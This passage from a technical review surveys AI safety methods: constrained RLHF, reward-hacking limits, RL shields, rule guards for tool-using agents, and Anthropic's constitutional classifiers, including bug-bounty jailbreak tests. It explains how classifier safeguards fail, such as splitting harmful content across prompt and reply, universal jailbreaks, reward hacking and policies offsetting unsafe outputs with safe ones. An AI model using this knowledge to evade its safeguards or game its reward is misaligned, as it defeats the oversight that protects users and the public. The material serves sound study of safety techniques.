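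−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two responses, and each s is +1 if crowdworkers marked the response as unsafe and −1 if they marked it as safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 2 to an unsafe response and −1 to a safe one, giving a loss of about 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term of the loss unchanged, but the total loss rises to 2.18 because the safe response now has a positive cost of 2. The loss therefore makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, so a limit on cost can be set relative to it.

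The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so they put the limit on the average cost instead. Their rule for the multiplier is

λ ← λ × e^(αλ(average cost − limit)),

which works like the simple rule above but keeps λ positive. The average is a moving one over recent responses. The policy trains on

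(R − λC) / (1 + λ),

where R is the helpfulness score, and the division keeps the updates from growing with λ. With λ at 1, helpfulness and cost have equal weight. With λ at 4, cost has 80% of the weight.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful responses to about half of their test prompts, and ran three rounds of training. In each round they collected responses from the current model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that had worked.

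The share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

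These are large improvements on both targets, although Alpaca was an easy model to improve. The test prompts came largely from safety categories and from attacks on earlier versions, so the results are weaker evidence about false refusals of ordinary requests.

The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third, perhaps because the new prompts were harder. The multiplier can't correct these errors, because a harmful response that the cost model scores below zero counts towards meeting the limit.

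### Comparison with fixed weights

To test whether adjusting the multiplier during training helped, the researchers also trained policies on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy with Alpaca. Policies trained with ν at 0.5 or below prioritized helpfulness at the expense of safety, while those trained with ν at 5 or above prioritized safety at the expense of helpfulness. With ν at 1 or 2, the policies improved on both, but by less than with Safe RLHF.

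In theory, a constraint should have only a small advantage over a fixed penalty weight. Once training settles, the constrained policy is maximising R − λC for one particular λ, and a developer who guessed that value could have fixed it from the start. The two-action example is an exception because no fixed weight singles out the 20% mix, but the KL penalty on a chatbot makes its behaviour change more gradually with the weight. Dai and colleagues tested no fixed weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so they may have missed a better one. Changing the weight during training may also help in itself, because a model that starts out unsafe needs a stronger penalty early on than later.

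Safe RLHF still required some manual choices. Dai and colleagues set the limit on average cost at 0 in the first round and tightened it to −3 for the other two. They also changed the multiplier's starting value and learning rate between rounds.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for models that handle images as well as text. With a fixed weight, the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model depended heavily on the value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When the same values were used only as starting points for a moving multiplier, the model beat the original in about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, regardless of the starting value. This is good evidence that the method saves developers from having to search for a suitable weight, which matters when each training run is expensive.

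The plain multiplier update was unstable for these models and could make them collapse, so Ji and colleagues capped the multiplier. Early in training, the model exceeded the cost limit and the multiplier quickly rose to the cap. It stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer, then rose and fell while the cost was near the limit, and finally dropped to zero.

Capping the multiplier weakens the limit, because a multiplier at its cap acts as a fixed weight. In the two-action example, a cap of 0.5 would leave the policy taking the risky action every time, since the multiplier could never reach 0.6. The developer would at least have a clear warning, because the limit would be broken and the multiplier would be stuck at its maximum.

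Ji and colleagues trained three models with the capped method and tested them on five benchmarks, using GPT-4o as the judge. In all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the trained model beat the original on both safety and helpfulness, winning on average 68% of the safety comparisons and 72% of the helpfulness comparisons. One LLaVA model trained only on the safety reward won 95.7% of the safety comparisons on the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 57.9% for the constrained version. A constraint puts little pressure on the policy to become safer than the limit requires, so a developer who wants that much safety has to set a tighter limit.

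Their data also suggests that harm is harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of helpfulness comparisons correctly, but the cost model got only 54.5% of safety comparisons right, barely better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, the figures rose to 86.3% and 80.4%.

### Stopping a reward before it misleads

Developers can also use a limit to stop reward hacking. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to rewards that combine several reward models.

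Their method reverses the roles in Safe RLHF. The main objective is now to stay close to the starting model, and the constraint is that each reward model's score should reach a chosen target. With a single reward model, the Lagrangian is

−KL(π, π₀) + λ(average score − target).

The multiplier λ rises while the score is below the target and falls when it is above. Dividing the objective by λ gives the ordinary RLHF reward with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/λ, so the method in effect adjusts β during training to stop at the target score. With several reward models, each has its own multiplier, so their relative weights also adjust during training.

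The difficulty is finding the target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, describes one procedure. The researchers train policies to maximise the reward model without any KL penalty, score the results with a more trusted "gold" model, and look for the point where further gains on the reward model stop improving the gold model's score. This takes extra training runs and a better judge than the reward model. A developer might use human ratings to judge helpfulness, but a better judge may not exist for rare and subtle harms.

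### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still produce some badly unsafe responses. Suppose a policy writes ten responses, nine with a cost of −1 and one badly unsafe response with a cost of 8. The average is −0.1, which meets a limit of 0. Even if the limit were tightened to −3, the policy could meet it by leaving the unsafe response alone and lowering the cost of the other nine to −4.3, perhaps by turning mild refusals into emphatic ones.

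*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. The paper demonstrates it with a model whose average cost was already under the limit although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make the model safer, because the model already met that limit.

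An average limit can also change which answers a policy learns, as the four answers to the locked-car question show. Answer B, the instructions with a few details missing, scored 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.20 for safety. Suppose a developer decides that B is just safe enough and requires an average safety score of at least 0.20. The policy can be more helpful on average than B by giving the complete instructions (A) five times out of six and the general explanation (C) once. This gives an average of exactly 0.20 for safety and about 0.92 for helpfulness. If the limit applied to each answer separately, A would be forbidden and B would be the most helpful answer allowed.

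Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), Peng and colleagues' method, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). A safe response then counts as zero, however safe it is, and can't offset an unsafe one. In the example with ten responses, the average rectified cost is 0.8 instead of −0.1. The average can reach zero only if the policy gives no unsafe responses.

During training, RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. Safe responses affect the policy only through their helpfulness score, while unsafe ones affect it through both helpfulness and cost. The penalty λ grows in proportion to the average rectified cost, which is never negative, so λ never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that λ therefore isn't a true Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory assumes that some policy can stay strictly below the limit, but no policy can have an average rectified cost below zero.

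The researchers trained Alpaca-7B and a smaller Llama model with RePO and compared them with versions trained with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model to evaluate responses to test prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset. They used GPT-4 to evaluate responses to a different set of prompts, which included 100 from that dataset.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
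|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, original | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama, before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The second row shows safety compensation. The average cost of −12.50 is far below any limit that Dai and colleagues set, yet the cost model classified more than 9% of the responses as unsafe. On Alpaca, RePO cut that share by more than half with nearly the same average cost, and its helpfulness score rose. We would expect these results if RePO does less to make safe responses even safer.

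The Llama comparison is harder to interpret because RePO's average cost was much lower there. Its policy was therefore stricter overall, and a tighter limit might have closed part of the gap for Safe RLHF. The two methods also update their penalties differently, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost alone.

GPT-4 rated only about 70% of the RePO models' responses as safe, while the cost model rated more than 90% as safe. The prompts were different, which may explain some of the gap. But Peng and colleagues also used the same cost model for training and evaluation, so the policies had learned to score well on it. Applying the limit to every response prevents safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but it doesn't help with harms that the cost model misses.

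RePO also brings back a weight that a developer has to choose, the cap on λ. Some responses will almost always be unsafe, so λ keeps growing, and the researchers cap it to keep training stable. At the cap, training still favours an unsafe response if its extra helpfulness exceeds the cap times its cost, and a response just over the boundary is penalised very little. This resembles the transform by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, which penalises scores below a threshold more heavily without forbidding them. RePO makes unsafe responses rarer during training, but it can't guarantee that the deployed policy won't write one. That guarantee would require a component that checks each action before it takes effect.

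## Shields that override unsafe actions

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that checks each action before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield automatically from a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from (preemptive shielding), or check the learner's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe (post-posed shielding). Post-posed shielding also works for a policy that has finished training, because the policy needs no changes.

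### A shield for a water tank

One of the paper's examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A learner opens and closes the inflow valve and must discover which water levels use the least energy. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

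The researchers write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and ∧ means "and". Under the second line, a valve that closes must stay closed for two more steps.

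A program combines the rule with the model of the tank into a game with 602 states. On each turn, the environment chooses how the water level changes, within the model's limits, and the controller chooses a valve setting. The program marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It then marks any state from which the environment can force a loss whatever the controller does, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

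Suppose the level is 94 litres and the learner tries to open the valve. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. The tank could reach 100 litres, so the shield keeps the valve closed. At 93 litres the worst case is 99, so the shield lets the valve open. The shield lets the valve close only if the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 could drain away before the valve can open again. It applies this limit even though the level might not fall at all in those three seconds.

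### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have two properties. Correctness means the system never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available. Minimal interference means the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation the learner might be unable to prevent afterwards.

The shield's correctness depends on its model covering everything the real environment can do. If the pump could deliver 3 litres a second, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. The proof would remain valid, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows that the model doesn't need exact probabilities. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the model must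 include every transition that can occur, but it may also include some that never do.

But those extra transitions make the shield stricter. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but a shield that allowed for 2 litres a second would block it. Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the model. Both properties also depend on the rule. The tank's shield would do nothing about dangerously hot water, because the rule doesn't cover temperature.

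If its rule and model are right, a shield prevents the tank from ever overflowing, including during training. With a penalty instead, the learner would have to overflow the tank to discover that this reduces its reward, and might keep doing so if other rewards outweighed the penalty. A limit on the average number of overflows would still allow a few. A trained filter generalises from labelled examples, so it can misjudge any new action.

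In the tank experiment, learners with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Computing the shield took less than a second. In a simple driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding didn't change the learner's performance in Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, but it prevented all violations of two rules about when to surface. The researchers gave that shield the game's internal state, including the exact depth and oxygen supply, whereas a shield outside a simulator would have to rely on sensors.

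### Limiting risk instead of excluding it

Some situations offer no completely safe action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore block actions whose risk is too high, instead of all actions with any risk. A recent version of the rule, in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), allows action a in state s if

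P(no violation in the next h steps | s, a) ≥ 1 − θ.

The probability P is calculated for the safest possible choices after a, and θ is the risk the developer accepts. If no action qualifies, the shield allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can let the agent enter a state where every later action is dangerous, but looking further ahead takes more computation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that calculates risks during play in a two-player version of Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

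The threshold also limits the risk of each decision, not the total risk. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, a shield with θ = 0.01 may allow all of them. The chance of at least one disaster is then 63%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk and also be maximally permissive. For example, suppose the limit is 5%, a robot enters room A or room B with equal probability, and each room has a shortcut with an 8% risk of an accident. Using the shortcut only in A, or only in B, gives a total risk of 4%, so both plans are acceptable. A shield that permits both plans must allow the shortcut in each room, but a robot that always used it would have a total risk of 8%. The shield therefore has to rule out at least one acceptable plan to stay within the limit.

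Developers can choose a shield with a safety guarantee and accept that it will rule out some options. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that uses a known model of the environment to keep total risk within a set limit. *ProSh* (2025) trains a network to estimate risk instead of using such a model. Its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are, so it is exposed to the kind of error that shields were meant to avoid.

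### Dependence on the shield

A learner that never experiences the consequences of unsafe actions may not learn to avoid them. With post-posed shielding, where the shield replaces unsafe actions after the learner chooses them, the learner may even learn to prefer those actions if it credits the reward to its original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay in place after training.

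Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a Snake agent that earned reward for cutting off its opponent, which required taking risks. They trained one version of the agent without a shield and three versions with shields. Two of the shields penalized the agent 100 points for each action they blocked. The strict shields blocked actions with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the lenient shield blocked actions with more than a 50% risk. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

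| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield, all the agents did about equally well, and none lost a game through a collision. Without one, the agent that had trained unshielded won the most games. The penalties helped, but the agent trained with them still won fewer games. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this agent had trouble connecting the penalty to the danger because it was punished for moves that might lead to a crash several steps later.

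Training behind a shield can make the policy less safe on its own, although the combined system is safer. This matters if a developer wants the policy to be a second safeguard in case the shield fails. Carr and colleagues report that agents can stay safe if developers phase the shield out gradually, so removing it all at once may account for some of the apparent dependence. Their agents and environments were different, so the two results don't directly conflict.

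### From water levels to language

The rule "never overfill the tank" can be written as a formula because a sensor can measure the level and engineers know how fast it can change. "Give no harmful advice" is harder to write as a formula because people disagree about which advice is harmful, and the same instructions for opening a locked car can help its owner or a thief. To plan ahead, a shield would also need a model of what readers do with the advice.

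A developer could write G(¬harmful), which means that no response is ever harmful, and have a classifier decide whether each one is harmful. The logic would be exact, but the guarantee would cover only what the classifier recognised as harmful.

Rules for language-model agents are easier to formalise when they concern tools. An agent that issues a refund has to call a particular function with an order number and a payment method, and a program can check both. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. One rule, triggered just before a household robot pours a liquid, stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.

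AgentSpec has no model of the environment and does not plan, so in the water tank example, whoever wrote the rule would have to work out the 93-litre limit.

With handwritten rules, the robot carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories. Without the rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. In a test with 750 risky coding requests, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's figure of over 90% seems to exclude two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they tested, so the rules might catch less in ordinary use.

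Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. Given the vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that have unsafe results, it wrote a rule banning all pouring, which would also prevent watering houseplants.

### Rules about the order of actions

Many rules for tool use depend on what the agent has already done. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks every proposed tool call against earlier ones. For example, an agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rule and the call history into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether the new call would break the rule. If it would, the language model has to generate another call. After too many failed attempts, Agent-C records an error instead.

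The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. "Completed tasks" below means tasks the agent finished without breaking the policy.

| Model | Conformance, unguarded | Conformance, Agent-C | Completed tasks, unguarded | Completed tasks, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

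On open-weight models, average conformance was 37.79% without a guard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's perfect scores are expected because it never executes a call that breaks its formal rules. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, because a guard that only blocked calls could have left many tasks unfinished. Part of the increase may be because a task finished by breaking the policy counts as a failure.

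A perfect score also doesn't mean the formal rules capture the policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains "gift_card", so a refund to a stranger's gift card would go through unless another check caught it. The rules also apply only to tool calls, so the agent could still give a customer bad advice in its replies.

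Chen, Kang and Li (2025) designed *ShieldAgent* to cover a wider range of policies. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into linear temporal logic. Other models and tools then assess whether the conditions in each rule are true, and a program checks the logic. The final decision uses learned weights for the rules. They found that treating every rule as absolute can cause many false alarms, because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate. In their tests, a simpler guard that rejected an agent's behaviour whenever GPT-4o classified it as breaking any rule wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of safe cases.

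ShieldAgent had a false positive rate of only 4.8%, and it identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken. When it gave a web agent feedback during tasks, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a maps site. Almost half of the successful GitLab tasks still broke a policy. Despite its name and its use of temporal logic, ShieldAgent is more like a trained classifier than like the water tank's shield.

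## Constitutional classifiers around a deployed model

A rule about tool calls can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a chemical weapon, because the text itself is harmful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore uses trained classifiers that read what users send and what Claude writes, and block text that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described one that needs much less compute.

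The policy isn't trained on the classifiers' verdicts, so it can't learn to exploit their mistakes, as it might learn to exploit a reward model's. People can still look for those mistakes. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

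### Training data from a written list

The constitution is a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products. The allowed list also contains harmful activities unrelated to chemistry, such as making counterfeit money. The classifier learns to let these through, so handling them depends on Claude's own training.

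The researchers turned the list into training data using a language model trained to be helpful but not harmless, which wrote requests for each category and then harmful and harmless replies to them. They increased the variety by translating, rewording and disguising these examples, and added a pool of ordinary harmless text. Sparrow's rule reward model takes a rule as input each time it scores a conversation, but here the researchers used the list only to generate training data. To change a category, developers edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, without needing new human labels.

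Adding synthetic examples of harmless content from the allowed categories improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40%. This is because a classifier that mistakes chemistry homework for weapons work needs a high threshold to keep false refusals down, which lets more attacks through.

### One classifier for the input, another for the output

The first version had two classifiers. One checked the user's input. The other checked Claude's reply as it was generated, estimating after each token the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply if that estimate passed a threshold. Either classifier could block an exchange on its own, regardless of how helpful the reply would have been.

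The output classifier can stop a reply midway, but sometimes it does so too late. Of about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts that the researchers tested, 117 had already revealed harmful information by the time the classifier stopped them.

The developers chose the two thresholds together to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false refusals below limits set in advance. Safe RLHF instead set a limit on harm and trained the model to be as helpful as possible within it.

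### Paying people to break it

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty programme, about 183 of whom actively participated. It offered them up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer by how much it included of the information in an unguarded model's answers. The researchers described the system's design to the testers and usually told them which answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

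The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five. The researchers believe that many reports scored highly more by exploiting the grading than by defeating the classifiers.

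A jailbreak that only sometimes gets full detail can help an attacker much less than its success rate suggests. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation in which a novice has a 95% chance of completing a step with full detail and a 50% chance with half the detail. If a jailbreak gives full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, the average chance per step is 77%. The chance of finishing a ten-step process then falls from 60% with an unguarded model to 7%. The researchers don't present this as a realistic estimate, since it treats the steps as independent and a real novice could ask follow-up questions about a failed step.

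They also measured each layer's contribution on a sample of the testers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against ordinary Claude. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

The tested system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, so it was unfit to deploy. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers on a constitution for chemical weapons that listed many more harmless categories. In automated tests with new kinds of attack, these classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

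False positives affect chemists more than the average suggests. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a very difficult science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so some of the mistakes probably come from limited knowledge of chemistry.

The human testing and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers never targeted the improved classifiers. They also note that the testers represent only some of the people who might attack a chatbot, that the test used preset questions, and that further testing would probably reveal new weaknesses. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty for the first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak. The paper doesn't describe any universal jailbreaks, so the two accounts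 may cover different rounds of testing.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing showed that attackers could split or disguise harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked dangerous alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the reply in the context of that prompt.

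The researchers compared the designs in another bounty programme, with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with two classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the one with an exchange classifier, which is less than half as many per query. At the thresholds used, both systems refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the exchange classifier's advantage did not come from blocking more.

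A single classifier given both sides thus did better than two classifiers given one side each. Splitting a check into two can discard information about how the parts relate, and combining the two outputs later can't recover it. *Pragma-VL*'s sequential reward model had a similar weakness, because the network that combined its scores didn't receive the prompt as input.

However, the experiment does not cleanly test this explanation. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the pair of classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier results suggest that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, which made the system 50% more expensive. This may be a bigger concern, because the larger model might have judged replies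 better even without seeing the prompts. The counts are also small, and if both systems had been equally vulnerable, chance alone would have produced two or fewer vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier system about a quarter of the time.

### A cheap check that can call a better one

Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. The researchers next built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

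The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes roughly 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Newer models and more efficient software reduced this further, to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier uses.

A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user, because the large classifier makes the decision. A miss is more serious because an exchange that the small classifier doesn't flag never reaches the large one. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

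OpenAI has used a related design, which Cunningham and colleagues describe from the company's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns a dangerous topic such as biology, and a second one that uses more compute runs only if it does. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts instead.

### A probe on the model's own activations

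Even a small classifier has to process every word again, although Claude has already done so. The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which reuses Claude's internal activations. At each token the probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations from all of Claude's layers, and w and b are learned weights. This is an attribute head's calculation followed by σ. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

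Training a probe to work on unfinished replies is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. The researchers avoid this by first averaging the probe's raw scores (before σ) over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block, and then giving each position in the text a weight in the loss of

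e^(z/τ) / (sum of e^(z/τ) over all positions),

where z is the averaged score and τ is set to 1. If a harmful exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 2, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe can then call the opening harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm would get nearly all the weight, so training punishes it heavily.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier tests, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can control the wording of a prompt more easily than the model's internal activations. The stored attacks are limited evidence for this because the attackers couldn't adapt them to the probe.

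The probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone, perhaps because their scores are less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is therefore a weighted sum:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 2. If the classifier scores it −1, the total is 0.65 and the system blocks it. If the classifier is more confident that the exchange is harmless and scores it −3, the total is −0.25 and the system allows it. In the first version, either classifier could block an exchange alone. Now a low enough score from one can outweigh a high score from the other, which prevents some false refusals but also means that an attack can succeed by lowering just one score far enough.

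### What the new system achieved

The table compares the four systems. The researchers measure computing cost relative to the pair of classifiers.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
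| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% as much computation as running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers of 2025. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The system would refuse 50 of every 100,000 exchanges.

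Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% reduction from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. The reduction is only about a third when compared with Anthropic's newer implementation of the two-classifier design, shown in the table's first row, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The rate covers all refused traffic, which could include some real attacks.

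The robustness figures suggest that the later systems were less vulnerable than the first, but they don't establish a ranking of the last three. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is too few to show that the probe made the system safer than the cascade. The evidence for reading both sides together is stronger when the three later systems are pooled. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and if all four systems were equally vulnerable, so few would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This calculation doesn't account for differences between the guarded models, and the researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions during the testing.

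None of the testers found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Nobody found one for the cascade during its bounty programme either, but experts working outside the programme found several using automated tools and considerable effort. Paid testers may therefore miss weaknesses that more determined attackers could find.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that software bugs can defeat even a perfect classifier. During the 2025 tests, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a larger gap in coverage, which lasted 11 months.

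### Classifiers in current products

Anthropic now uses classifiers to release one model at two levels of access. According to their *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos. In 2025, Anthropic had already described exempting some manually vetted users from its classifiers. It also paid for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them.

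According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the public version's classifiers screen for offensive hacking techniques, attempts to copy the model's abilities and certain kinds of AI development, as well as weapons of mass destruction. Each additional classifier adds false alarms. If four classifiers each blocked a different 0.1% of harmless requests, together they would block 0.4%.

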